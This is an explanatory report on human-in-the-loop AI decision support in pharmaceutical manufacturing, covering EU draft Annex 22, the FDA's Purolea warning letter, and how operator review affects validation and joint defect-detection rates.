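# Human-in-the-loop decision support in pharmaceutical operations: operator responsibility, validation and performance monitoring

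## Where AI advice enters pharmaceutical operations

In human-in-the-loop decision support, a computer model gives advice and a person decides before anything takes effect. Drug manufacturers use or are testing it for everyday production questions, such as whether a vial is defective, how serious a departure from procedure was, or whether a production record is complete. Most of the models are machine-learning models, which are trained on examples, such as photographs of good and cracked vials, rather than programmed with explicit rules. The person who decides is the operator, who may work on the filling line, in the laboratory or in quality assurance.

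An operator who makes the decision after receiving AI advice is a safeguard, and could also reduce how much a firm has to test the model. The European Union's draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing would allow less testing in this case, but the firm would have to define and monitor the operator's role. The draft also appears as *Annex 22* of PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on it in July 2025, which has since closed. A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still described the text as a draft as late as 19 October 2026.

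### The rules and the people who answer for them

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality. It covers premises, equipment, raw materials, training, written procedures and records. GMP regulates the whole process largely because testing a sample of the finished product can easily miss defects. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would hold 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. Quality therefore has to come from the way the factory works. Under US law, a drug made outside the rules counts as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, so failures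 of procedure and record-keeping matter in their own right.

Each firm has a quality unit with authority to approve or reject procedures, records and batches. In the United States, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, also gives this unit authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that staff fully investigated any that did. The most important of these records is the batch record, a step-by-step account of who did what, with which materials and at what readings, when the firm made one batch.

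In the European Union, the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify every batch before the firm may sell it. The Qualified Person must personally make sure that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national duties, and that the certification is entered in a register. They may delegate another 21 checks to trained staff or third parties but remain responsible for them. These include whether all records are complete and whether investigations have gone far enough to support certification. Where firms use AI advice, it tends to inform these delegated checks, several steps before the Qualified Person signs the certificate.

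A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or limit, such as a cold store running too warm for an hour, that the firm must record, classify and, where needed, investigate. WHO (2013) guidance for vaccine makers gives deviation handling a key role in a quality system. However, *What is a deviation?*, a note from the specialist publisher GMP-Verlag, states that no universal definition exists and each company must set its own. Firms commonly class deviations as minor, major or critical, and the class influences how much investigation follows. Annex 16 allows a Qualified Person to certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation, provided that the product still meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the effect on quality, safety or efficacy negligible. If a deviation has been classed too low, it may reach the Qualified Person without enough investigation.

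Computer systems in a factory need validation, meaning documented evidence that they do what they are intended to do. The firm writes down its requirements, tests the system against them, records the results and has responsible people approve them. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes how teams used to fill binders with protocols, test results and signatures. Annex 11, the European rules on computerised systems, had its last substantive update in 2011, and its drafters did not have machine learning in mind, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

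The word "validation" has a different meaning in machine learning than in GMP. Machine learning developers use a validation dataset while they are still adjusting the model, and they hold back a separate test dataset for the final evaluation. A data scientist who reports good validation results may therefore be claiming much less than a GMP inspector would understand.

### Deciding, advising and supervising

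Suppose a camera photographs each vial on an inspection line and a model marks the image "accept" or "reject". If a "reject" mark triggers an arm that pushes the vial off the belt, and nobody looks at that vial again, the model decides. The model only advises if the vial waits for an inspector to see the mark and record the decision. The arm may also act on every mark while a person watches the overall reject rate and can stop the line. That person only supervises, and may never see a vial that the model got wrong.

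In practice, advice differs from supervision in what happens when the person does nothing. The vial stays where it is if the model only advises, whereas the model's mark stands if the person is supervising it. A firm can blur this distinction with a default, such as a screen that accepts the model's mark after ten seconds, and the software may still log a human decision. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice or the absence of it instead of checking for oneself, can blur the distinction further.

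The literature does not use these words consistently. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui et al., 2025) uses "supervisory mode" for an arrangement in which a model recommends and a person makes the final decision, which this report calls advice. The paper also describes human feedback as an active part of the model's own inference or learning. Decision support does not require this, because an inspector can overrule a mark, and so change what happens to the vial, without changing the model.

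### Static and adaptive models, deterministic and probabilistic outputs

A model can be static or adaptive regardless of who makes the decision. A static model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. An adaptive model, which draft Annex 22 calls "dynamic", keeps learning from new data during use, so it is no longer exactly the model the firm tested. A firm can also retrain a static model, but it does so deliberately and can assess the new version before anyone relies on it.

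A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic model may give different outputs. Large language models, the text generators behind chatbots, are usually probabilistic because the software picks each next word partly at random. Such a model can still be static if its parameters are frozen, even though its answers vary.

A model that reports a confidence score is still deterministic if the same photograph always yields the same result, such as "reject" with a score of 0.83. "The same input" means the same data, not the same object. If an inspector sends one vial past the camera twice, under slightly different light or with the liquid still swirling, the model receives two different images, and even a deterministic model may accept the vial the first time and reject it the second.

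Draft Annex 22 would exclude adaptive and probabilistic models, including language models, from critical GMP applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

### What firms use and what they only propose

There is less evidence of actual AI use in pharmaceutical operations than the amount written about it suggests. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects uses that companies have raised with regulators and lists them in its *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), mostly without naming the tool. A few entries, including a general one on manufacturing and supply, contain the phrase "used or explored", so it is unclear whether any factory uses the tools.

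That list, from a 2024 survey, includes automated visual inspection. Romero-Obon and colleagues go further, reporting that firms have deployed deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) to find particles, cracks and wrong fill volumes in injectable products, with better sensitivity and specificity than older rule-based cameras. However, they are citing other publications and give no counts from a particular production line.

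For process monitoring, EMA lists process models, digital twins (simulations that run alongside a real process) and a vision algorithm that counts the microcarriers used in cell manufacturing. Romero-Obon and colleagues describe models that use in-process measurements to predict how a product will dissolve, often with an operator checking the output before acting on it. Their estimate that 35% of companies are piloting or deploying AI in ongoing process verification deserves little weight because it draws on a consultancy report, Forbes and a trade magazine, and counts trials together with routine use.

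The intake of side-effect reports is outside manufacturing but raises the same problem of review. Companies told European regulators that they are using AI, or exploring its use, to extract information from individual reports, code it in the standard medical dictionary, translate it and draft the case narrative.

The best-documented real use in manufacturing is a failure. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, apparently its first to address AI in drug manufacturing explicitly. The trade news outlet BioSpace reported that the company had used AI to write its operating procedures, product specifications and master batch records (the templates for individual batch records) without adequate review by its quality unit. The company had also skipped process validation, the required evidence that a manufacturing process works reliably. When investigators asked why,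 staff said the AI agent had never identified the requirement. The FDA did not accept this explanation, and Purolea has since stopped making drugs. A reviewer who checks a draft only for mistakes in the text will not find an omission of this kind.

Amin reports a pilot of AI deviation classification on old records. AI review of batch records is, on this evidence, still a proposal. Software could plausibly flag a missing entry or a reading outside its limit and leave the decision to a reviewer, but EMA's list does not include this use. Romero-Obon and colleagues call AI recommendations common in batch release, but they do so in a general description of ways of working and give no case.

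### Two working examples

In the advisory form of the vial inspection line described earlier, a static, deterministic model marks each vial "accept" or "reject". An inspector sees both the vial and the mark, then decides whether to accept or reject the vial.

In the deviation example, a quality office receives a technician's report that a cold store holding filled vials was above its temperature limit for forty minutes. The model reads the report and proposes classifying the deviation as "minor". A quality reviewer then approves or changes that classification, perhaps after learning that the same store drifted above its limit twice last month.

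Amin tested a task similar to the deviation example on 120 anonymised records from past projects, in a sandbox isolated from live records. The model classified each record as minor, major or critical using features such as the type of system affected, the impact on the product, how often the problem had recurred and the length of the description. Reviewers accepted, modified or rejected each proposal and recorded their reasons. Quality assurance separately reviewed the high-risk outputs, including any with a confidence below 0.8. Agreement with quality assurance's consensus rating was 82% when people worked alone and 90% when they had the model's advice, a difference of about ten records. The result is encouraging for a small trial, but the trial did not test how reviewers would treat the same advice after six months of live work.

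The standard used in that trial points to a difference between the examples. Several experts or a laboratory can usually establish whether a vial is cracked, but classifying a deviation is a judgement, and the nearest thing to a correct answer is what experienced colleagues agree on. An inspector may also see thousands of vials in a shift, while a reviewer may spend an hour on one deviation.

### Counting the errors

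Vials are the easier case for explaining how to measure a model. The counts below are invented and show how the model marked 10,000 vials before any inspector decided on them.

| | Marked "reject" | Marked "accept" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective vials | 95 | 5 (false accepts) | 100 |
| Good vials | 198 (false rejects) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

When the model marks a defective vial "accept", the error is called a false accept and can harm a patient. Marking a good vial "reject", a false reject, mostly costs money, though enough false rejects can contribute to a shortage.

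Sensitivity is the share of defective vials that the model marks "reject", here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of good vials that it marks "accept", here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. If the firm sets the model to reject on weaker signs of a defect, sensitivity usually rises and specificity falls. Both measures can also be calculated for each class of deviation. For example, sensitivity for "critical" is the share of truly critical deviations that the model proposes as critical.

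Overall accuracy, the share of all marks that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when defects are rare. Accuracy here is just under 98%, but a model that accepted every vial would reach 99% with a sensitivity of zero.

Because defects are rare, the 2% of good vials that the model wrongly rejects outnumber the real defects, and about two in three "reject" marks in the table are wrong. Only about one in 1,900 "accept" marks is wrong. An inspector soon learns that a "reject" is often a false alarm and an "accept" is nearly always right, yet all five dangerous vials are among the accepted ones. If the firm saved time by having the inspector re-examine only the rejected vials, those five would pass however careful the inspector was, and the combined sensitivity of model and inspector could not exceed the model's 95%.

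## What regulators require when a person makes the final decision

Regulators have begun to address how much of a model's output a person must review, and whether that review can make up for less testing of the model. The most detailed text is the European Union's six-page draft Annex 22. The US FDA relies on older regulations, which it applied to AI in an April 2026 warning letter.

### Which uses the European draft covers

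The draft would apply only to critical GMP applications, which it describes as those with a "direct impact" on patients, products or data, but it does not define that phrase. In its consultation comments, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that firms unsure of the boundary may treat too many uses as critical. It also argued that risk does not fall neatly into two classes, and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

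The vial model is clearly critical, because a false accept can send a cracked vial to a patient. It is less clear whether the deviation model is critical. The class it proposes affects what the Qualified Person knows when certifying the batch, but several people make decisions between that proposal and certification, so a firm could argue that the model's impact is indirect.

The draft gives little support to the broader argument that no model is critical as long as a person makes the final decision. Clause 3.3 deals specifically with models that advise a human operator, and it is part of an annex that covers only critical applications. If a human decision were enough to take a model out of the annex, the clause would apply to nothing.

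### Two uses of "human-in-the-loop"

The draft uses the term "human-in-the-loop" in two contexts and sets different conditions for each. One is the use of generative AI and large language models in non-critical work, which the scope section covers. Qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for making sure that the output suits its intended use, and the firm may consider the annex's other principles where they apply. Using a language model to draft a summary of a training session would probably count as non-critical work.

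Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 concern static, deterministic models that advise an operator in critical applications. Under these clauses, the operator's duties depend on how much the firm has tested the model.

The draft would keep language models out of critical applications, however carefully a person checks the output. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a trade article, introduces the term through the passage on generative AI, which could lead readers to think that human review makes a language model acceptable anywhere in a plant. In the deviation example, a static, deterministic classifier could advise the quality reviewer whether or not deviation classification is critical, but a language model could do so only if the firm can defend the classification as non-critical.

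### What the draft expects of people

Clause 2.1 calls for close cooperation among everyone involved, from the choice of algorithm through to daily operation. Its open-ended list includes process experts, quality assurance, data scientists, IT and consultants. It does not mention operators, who may be the first to know that condensation on cold vials looks like a crack in the camera images. All personnel need adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and the right level of access. Under clause 2.2, the manufacturer should have the documentation and review it even when a supplier provides the model.

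Clause 3.1 requires the firm to describe the model's intended use in detail, including the tasks it will "assist or automate". The description must cover the data the model will receive, with all common and rare variations, and any limitations or likely faulty inputs. For the vial line, that could mean the vial sizes, the fill levels, the kinds of crack and the air bubbles that resemble particles. An expert in the process is responsible for the adequacy of the description, and the firm must approve it before acceptance testing starts. If the firm adds an inspector after a poor test result to compensate for it, the intended use has changed and the firm would have to revise the description.

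Under Clause 4.3, "No decrease", the acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If inspectors working alone catch 90 of every 100 defective vials, the model should catch at least 90. The firm therefore needs an unaided baseline, a measurement of how well people do the task without AI advice. ISPE replied that a direct comparison is not always possible, because introducing AI may change the process itself, and proposed wording that would accept equivalent performance.

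The clause is hard to apply to decision support because a model that advises an inspector does not replace the inspector. The draft does not specify whether the standard applies to the model alone or to the final decisions the inspector makes with the model's advice. A mediocre model may improve those decisions if it detects defects that people tend to miss, and a very good one may make them worse if inspectors stop looking for defects themselves.

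Clause 8.2 makes human review part of approving test results. During testing, the system should record which features of the data led to each classification, for example as a heat map laid over the photograph. Someone then reviews whether those features make sense. If the heat map shows that the model rejected cracked vials because of a mark on their tray, its good test score does not show that it can detect cracks. The review takes place before the model goes into use, and the draft does not require the firm to show heat maps to the inspector on the line.

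Under Clause 9.2, the firm should set a confidence threshold and consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence score is very low. The inspector would then judge the vial without a suggestion from the model. This precaution is sensible, but it does not protect against a cracked vial that the model accepts with a high score.

Clause 10.1 extends change control, the formal assessment of changes before a firm makes them, to the whole process that the model assists. On a plain reading, this includes the steps people perform, so a firm that halved the time an inspector has for each vial would have to evaluate whether the model needs retesting.

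### The condition about reduced testing

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 contain the draft's main requirements for the operator. Both apply where a model gives an input to a human decision and, in the words of the PIC/S text, "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". Clause 3.3 requires the firm to include the operator's responsibility in the description of intended use. The firm should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested, this "may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output".

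In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari reads the two clauses as allowing a firm to test the model less in exchange for documenting and monitoring the person as part of the process. He considers the human side harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

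Many summaries omit the condition linking the user's responsibility to reduced testing. The European Commission's official consultation page, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, mentions only "procedures for human review when necessary". *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a summary by the consultancy QbD Group, advises firms to define the user's involvement and responsibility clearly but does not link this to reduced testing.

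As worded, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 do not apply to a firm that tests its vial model as thoroughly as it would without an inspector. The firm would still have to train its inspectors and keep batch records under ordinary GMP, and it might be wise to measure the inspectors' performance anyway. A reader of these summaries would assume that the same duties apply to every decision made with AI advice. The summaries also omit the reason for the monitoring, which is that when a firm uses the inspector to justify testing the model less, the inspector's performance becomes part of the evidence that the process works.

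The condition is vague because "diminished" implies a normal amount of testing, which the draft does not define. Under clause 5.2, the test dataset should be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the clause gives no number, and how much testing a firm can safely cut is a separate statistical question. No clause directly permits a firm to test less. The permission is only implied by the duties that apply when it does, so a cautious firm would record a risk-based justification for every test it shortened or left out.

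### From consultation to final text

The European Commission and PIC/S opened their joint consultation on 7 July 2025 (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025) and closed it on 7 October. It drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting with industry in February 2026, EMA said it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI even in critical applications, if a robust risk-based framework were in place. The regulators took no position on the request.

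Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU inspectors' group responsible for the draft, said in an interview with Cell & Gene, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on products and patients instead of by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. If they do, they could replace the exclusion of language models from critical work with a set of conditions, probably including human review.

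EMA called an expert workshop on this question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafting group the next day. Much of the discussion was to concern guardrails, which are automatic controls that block or flag unsuitable output. On the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts what level and form of human oversight firms still need once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether any critical decisions are unsuitable for every combination of guardrails and oversight.

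EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) included a separate 55-minute session, with questions, on human oversight and accountability. A speaker from EFPIA, the European association of large drug companies, was due to lead it. Speakers from EFPIA and two other industry and professional bodies were to lead all six topics, so a report from the workshop may reflect the industry's view more strongly than other views, although EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

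The timetable slipped in the same month. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give "early 2027" for publication. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) is compatible with that date. Under the plan, the inspectors send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission must then adopt and publish it. The inspectors plan to deliver the revised Annex 11 and the revised GMP chapter on documentation in the same quarter.

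Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, which repeated the older end-of-year date. EMA had said it expected a report from the workshop, but neither that report nor a revised draft appears to have been published by then. Firms can prepare for the duties in clauses 3.3 and 10.5, but it is too early to write procedures around the clauses' exact wording.

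### The Purolea warning letter

US regulations do not mention AI. In its webinar announcement *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (March 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter took the view that the regulations are flexible enough to cover AI, and that a manufacturer must justify and defend it like any other GMP control. The relevant provision for AI-written documents is 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It applies regardless of who or what wrote the first draft.

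The FDA used this paragraph against Purolea, the firm discussed earlier for its AI-written procedures and missing process validation. FDA investigators had visited its plant in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. In the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agency accepted that a firm may use AI to help create documents, but held that the firm must then check that they are accurate and comply with GMP. Purolea had not checked them. The agency separately recorded "overreliance" on AI, giving the missing process validation as its example.

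The letter also requires an authorised member of Purolea's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" if the company resumes production and uses AI in GMP work.

AI was one of the firm's many problems. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients, including some at high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. It had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' results were reliable. The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The products included homeopathic remedies for shingles and genital herpes, which the FDA also considered unapproved new drugs.

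It is reasonable to see Purolea as an ordinary quality-unit case in which AI happened to write the documents. The passage on AI comes directly after the finding that the quality unit had failed in its duties, and cites the same regulation. The firm would have broken the same paragraph of that regulation if it had copied its procedures from another company's website and used them unread. In *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026), the law firm Epstein Becker Green likewise points out that drugs must comply with GMP "with or without AI" and that the manufacturer remains liable.

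This reading explains the violation well but not the condition for future production. Section 211.22 requires approval of procedures and specifications, but the condition covers any output from an AI agent used in GMP work. Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, has since repeated the condition in general terms. In remarks quoted by National Law Review, he added that the reviewer must be an expert and must clear the output before anyone acts on it. He also warned that the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation.

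### How much review is enough

Taken literally, the FDA's condition does not allow a firm to review only a sample of outputs. The deviation example would meet it, because a quality reviewer already approves or changes every proposed class. The vial line might not, even if an inspector looked at every vial, because the FDA requires clearance by the quality unit and line inspectors often belong to production. The agency seems unlikely to want quality staff to clear thousands of individual marks every shift. The letter is addressed to one firm that used AI agents to write documents, and it does not bind other manufacturers as a regulation would. Still, neither the letter nor Davis's quoted remarks contains an exception for simple or thoroughly tested classifiers.

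The law firm Epstein Becker Green asks whether staff should review an AI tool's output less once the tool has proved reliable. Under one possible standard, a company would need a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, so stronger validation would justify lighter checking. The firm's lawyers think this standard could encourage innovation. Without it, they argue, quality staff have little reason to check less, because the FDA may hold them responsible for whatever they miss. The lawyers see some hope in guidance that the FDA's drug centre plans to issue. They also suggest that the agency could one day assess AI tools itself under a voluntary programme, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same product.

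Under clause 10.5 of the European draft, the amount of review depends on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model. A firm may have to review every output if the process is critical and the model is lightly tested. With stronger test results, it could presumably argue for less review.

ISPE nevertheless found the clause too prescriptive and warned that it might discourage the use of machine learning. Its proposed wording keeps the record-keeping duty and the condition about diminished testing. The criticality of the process and the level of testing would "inform the level of review of the output". This is close to what the draft already provides, and ISPE disagrees mainly in its reasons. It objects to consistent manual review of every output and prefers automated monitoring, in which software uses set thresholds to flag anomalies and experts review only those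 cases.

ISPE is right that reviewing thousands of nearly always correct outputs takes time and may achieve little, but its alternative of reviewing only flagged outputs is poorly suited to clause 10.5. Flagging catches only errors that the software detects as unusual, so it would miss a cracked vial accepted with high confidence. Thorough testing would show how often this happens and make selective review much easier to defend, but clause 10.5 applies only when a firm has cut back on testing.

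Reviewing every output can fail too, as a case from Bhandari's consulting work shows. A European drug company had built a tool that read deviation reports, asked the person reporting a few questions and proposed a risk class. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review later compared the results by site and found that one site's deviations were always classified as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a report did not contain words such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation low or medium, and some of those deviations should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

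This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. The reviewers saw one report at a time, and the error was visible only across several months of reports. Their review would have met both the FDA's condition and a procedure requiring review of every output under clause 10.5, but they would still have missed the error. A firm that supplies both markets can satisfy the strictest reading of either text by having qualified quality staff review everything, but it would also need to look at trends to catch such errors.

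The final annex is unlikely to set a numerical standard. At the February meeting, industry asked EMA for templates, checklists and worked examples. The regulators answered that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that companies remain responsible for compliance.

### Other guidance and the EU AI Act

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which carries the FDA's notice, lists headings such as "human-centric by design", "risk-based approach" and "clear context of use". Either side of the dispute over review could cite these. The principles extend to manufacturing but are not binding, according to *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* on the Polish legal news site Infor.pl.

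EMA regards a report on AI from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) as an important foundation for future guidance on using AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. EMA has also surveyed regulators and companies on what its own guidance should cover. Human oversight ranked first in the early results, and the agency plans to consult on a question-and-answer document in 2027.

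The EU AI Act, which is not specific to medicines, names automation bias in Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, particularly where it gives recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Draft Annex 22 does not mention automation bias, although monitoring the operator's performance under clause 3.3 could reveal it.

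Most of the plant tools discussed here probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act defines high-risk AI through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, but not making medicines. Annex I covers AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including those on medical devices and lifts, but not EU medicines legislation. An inspection camera might have come under the Act as part of a machine, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to exempt machinery from direct application of the Act. They also agreed that AI functions that only assist users would not automatically count as high-risk if a failure creates no health or safety risk.

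Firms could easily overlook one exception. The employment uses in Annex III include AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If a manufacturer used AI to score its inspectors' performance, perhaps to comply with clause 3.3, that tool could be high-risk even though the vial model is not.

Under the provisional agreement of May 2026, the duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq, the legislators intended to adopt the agreement formally before 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to start.

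Even where Article 14 applies, compliance is difficult to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources. GMP inspectors would face the same choice under clause 3.3. They can check in minutes that a firm has written down the operator's responsibility, but finding out whether an operator notices a cracked vial that the model has accepted requires a test with vials whose condition is already known.

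## How human review changes what must be validated

A model may detect 95 of every 100 cracked vials, but if an inspector makes the final decision, the production line may reject more or fewer than 95, depending on how the inspector uses the model's marks. The firm therefore has to validate the model, the screen that displays its output, the written procedure and the operator together, as one decision process.

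### The parts of the decision process

A vial can be handled wrongly even when the model classifies it correctly. Romero-Obon and colleagues describe human-in-the-loop systems as layers that collect data, prepare it, run the model, present the output for human review and carry out the approved decision. On a vial line, the screen might show the mark for one vial while the inspector is looking at the next, or the inspector might record a reject while the vial stays on the belt. Ordinary system testing can find both faults because neither depends on anyone's judgement.

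The inspector's judgement is harder to test because it varies with the working conditions. If the firm moves the mark to a more prominent place on the screen, or rewrites the instruction on what counts as a crack, the model will produce the same marks, but inspectors may follow them more or less often. A test with a different screen, or at a more relaxed pace, therefore reveals little about inspectors' decisions on the real line. In the deviation example, a form that opens with "minor" already filled in could lead to different decisions from one where the reviewer enters a class first, even if both forms use the same model.

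### What a shorter model test can leave out

Draft Annex 22 implies, but does not state, that a firm may test less when a person reviews the output, and it does not list which tests the firm may drop. Clause 2.3 of the PIC/S text ties all activities to the risk to patients, products and data. A firm could cite this clause to argue for doing less work on a topic, but hardly for leaving the topic out.

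Human review may reduce the number of test cases needed. The draft sets no minimum, so a firm could argue that fewer cases, with a wider margin of error, are adequate when a person examines every vial afterwards. It might also test each vial size at one line speed instead of three. Both reductions are inferences from the draft's risk-based approach, and a GMP inspector may not accept them.

Other parts of validation, such as defining the inputs, have to stay because the remaining results mean little without them. If the firm never checked whether the model works on brown glass, the inspector cannot know that the model's marks on brown vials are close to guesses.

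The firm also still needs to test the model on subgroups. Clause 3.2 suggests dividing the inputs by characteristics such as site, equipment, material, and the type and severity of defect, and the test set should be large enough for each subgroup. A model that finds all 90 large cracks but only 5 of 10 hairline cracks has an overall sensitivity of 95%, even though it misses half of the hairline cracks. Bhandari's case in Pharmaceutical Online, in which the classifier rated a packaging site's deviations too low, suggests that human review is a poor substitute for testing each subgroup.

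Test data must remain independent of training data, since a model can score well on vials it has effectively memorised. The draft asks firms to restrict and log access to the test data and to keep no copies elsewhere. If the data come from physical objects, the final test should generally not include vials that developers used to build the model, though a firm with few cracked reference vials may be tempted to reuse them. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model or, if the firm is too small for that, should work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen the data. These precautions matter more when the test is small. In a test with 20 defective vials, a single vial that is mislabelled or was also used in training can shift the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

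Change control and monitoring of the model have to continue after the test. The draft gives the example of lighting that deteriorates or changes, which could gradually make a model less accurate. An inspector who sees one vial at a time may not notice this, so the firm still has to track the model's results and check that the images resemble those used in the test.

### Joint sensitivity

Romero-Obon and colleagues write that human expertise in the loop protects patient safety and product quality. An inspector's effect on the safety of the vial line depends on two rates that a firm can measure. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the inspector corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the model's correct outputs that the inspector changes to a wrong decision.

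For defective vials, the calculation is short. Let Sm be the model's sensitivity, o the wrongful override rate and c the catch rate, with both rates measured on defective vials only. The model correctly marks a share Sm of these vials "reject". The inspector wrongly accepts a share o of them, which leaves Sm(1 − o) rejected. The model misses the remaining share, 1 − Sm, and the inspector catches a share c of those. The joint sensitivity S, the share of defective vials that model and inspector together reject, is the sum of the two:

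S = Sm(1 − o) + (1 − Sm)c

Suppose the model's sensitivity is 0.95, the inspector wrongly overrides 2% of its correct rejects, and the inspector's catch rate for defective vials the model misses is 0.80. The joint sensitivity is then 0.931 + 0.040 = 0.971. Of 1,000 defective vials, the model marks 950 "reject" and the inspector lets 19 of these through. The model misses the other 50, and the inspector catches 40 of them, so the line rejects 971.

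With a catch rate of 0.30, the joint sensitivity falls to 0.946, slightly below the model's own 0.950. The inspector still corrects 15 of the model's 50 errors but adds 19 new ones.

The inspector breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors added, or (1 − Sm)c = Sm × o. In the example, this gives a catch rate of 0.019 / 0.05 = 0.38. Below that rate, the firm would detect more defects by following the model's marks without an inspector. The break-even point depends heavily on the model's quality, as the following figures show for the same 2% wrongful override rate.

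| Model's sensitivity | Joint sensitivity at a catch rate of 0.30 | Joint sensitivity at a catch rate of 0.80 | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.978 | None |

As the model improves, it misses fewer defects that an inspector could catch and correctly rejects more vials that an inspector could wrongly accept. Once the model's sensitivity exceeds about 98%, an inspector with this override rate lowers the joint sensitivity even if they catch every defect the model misses. The firm would then gain more from reducing wrongful overrides, for example by asking for a second opinion before anyone accepts a vial that the model has rejected.

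If the inspector re-examines only the rejected vials, the catch rate for defective vials is zero and the joint sensitivity falls to 0.931.

If the model can also return "undecided", the inspector judges a third group of defective vials without a suggestion. To include this group in the overall detection rate, the firm multiplies the group's share of all defective vials by the inspector's detection rate for the group, then adds the result. The firm needs to measure that detection rate separately, because vials the model can't classify may also be difficult for people to judge.

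### Why independent errors are a flattering assumption

Calculating the joint result from separate tests of the model and the inspector, by multiplying their miss rates, relies on two assumptions. The first is that the inspector never overrides a correct reject. The second is that their errors are independent, so the inspector is as likely to detect a defect the model missed as any other defect. Under these assumptions, if the model misses 5% of defects and an inspector working alone misses 10%, both miss 0.5%, for a joint sensitivity of 0.995.

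The second assumption usually fails because some defects are hard for both the model and the inspector to detect. Suppose that 80 of 100 defective vials have obvious cracks and 20 have faint ones. The model finds all the obvious cracks and 15 of the faint ones. An inspector alone finds 78 obvious cracks and 12 faint ones, 90 in total. All five vials that the model misses have faint cracks, and the inspector detects only 60% of faint cracks, so the catch rate is about 0.60 instead of 0.90. With the wrongful override rate of 2%, the joint sensitivity is 0.961. The pair would miss 39 of every 1,000 defective vials, almost eight times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

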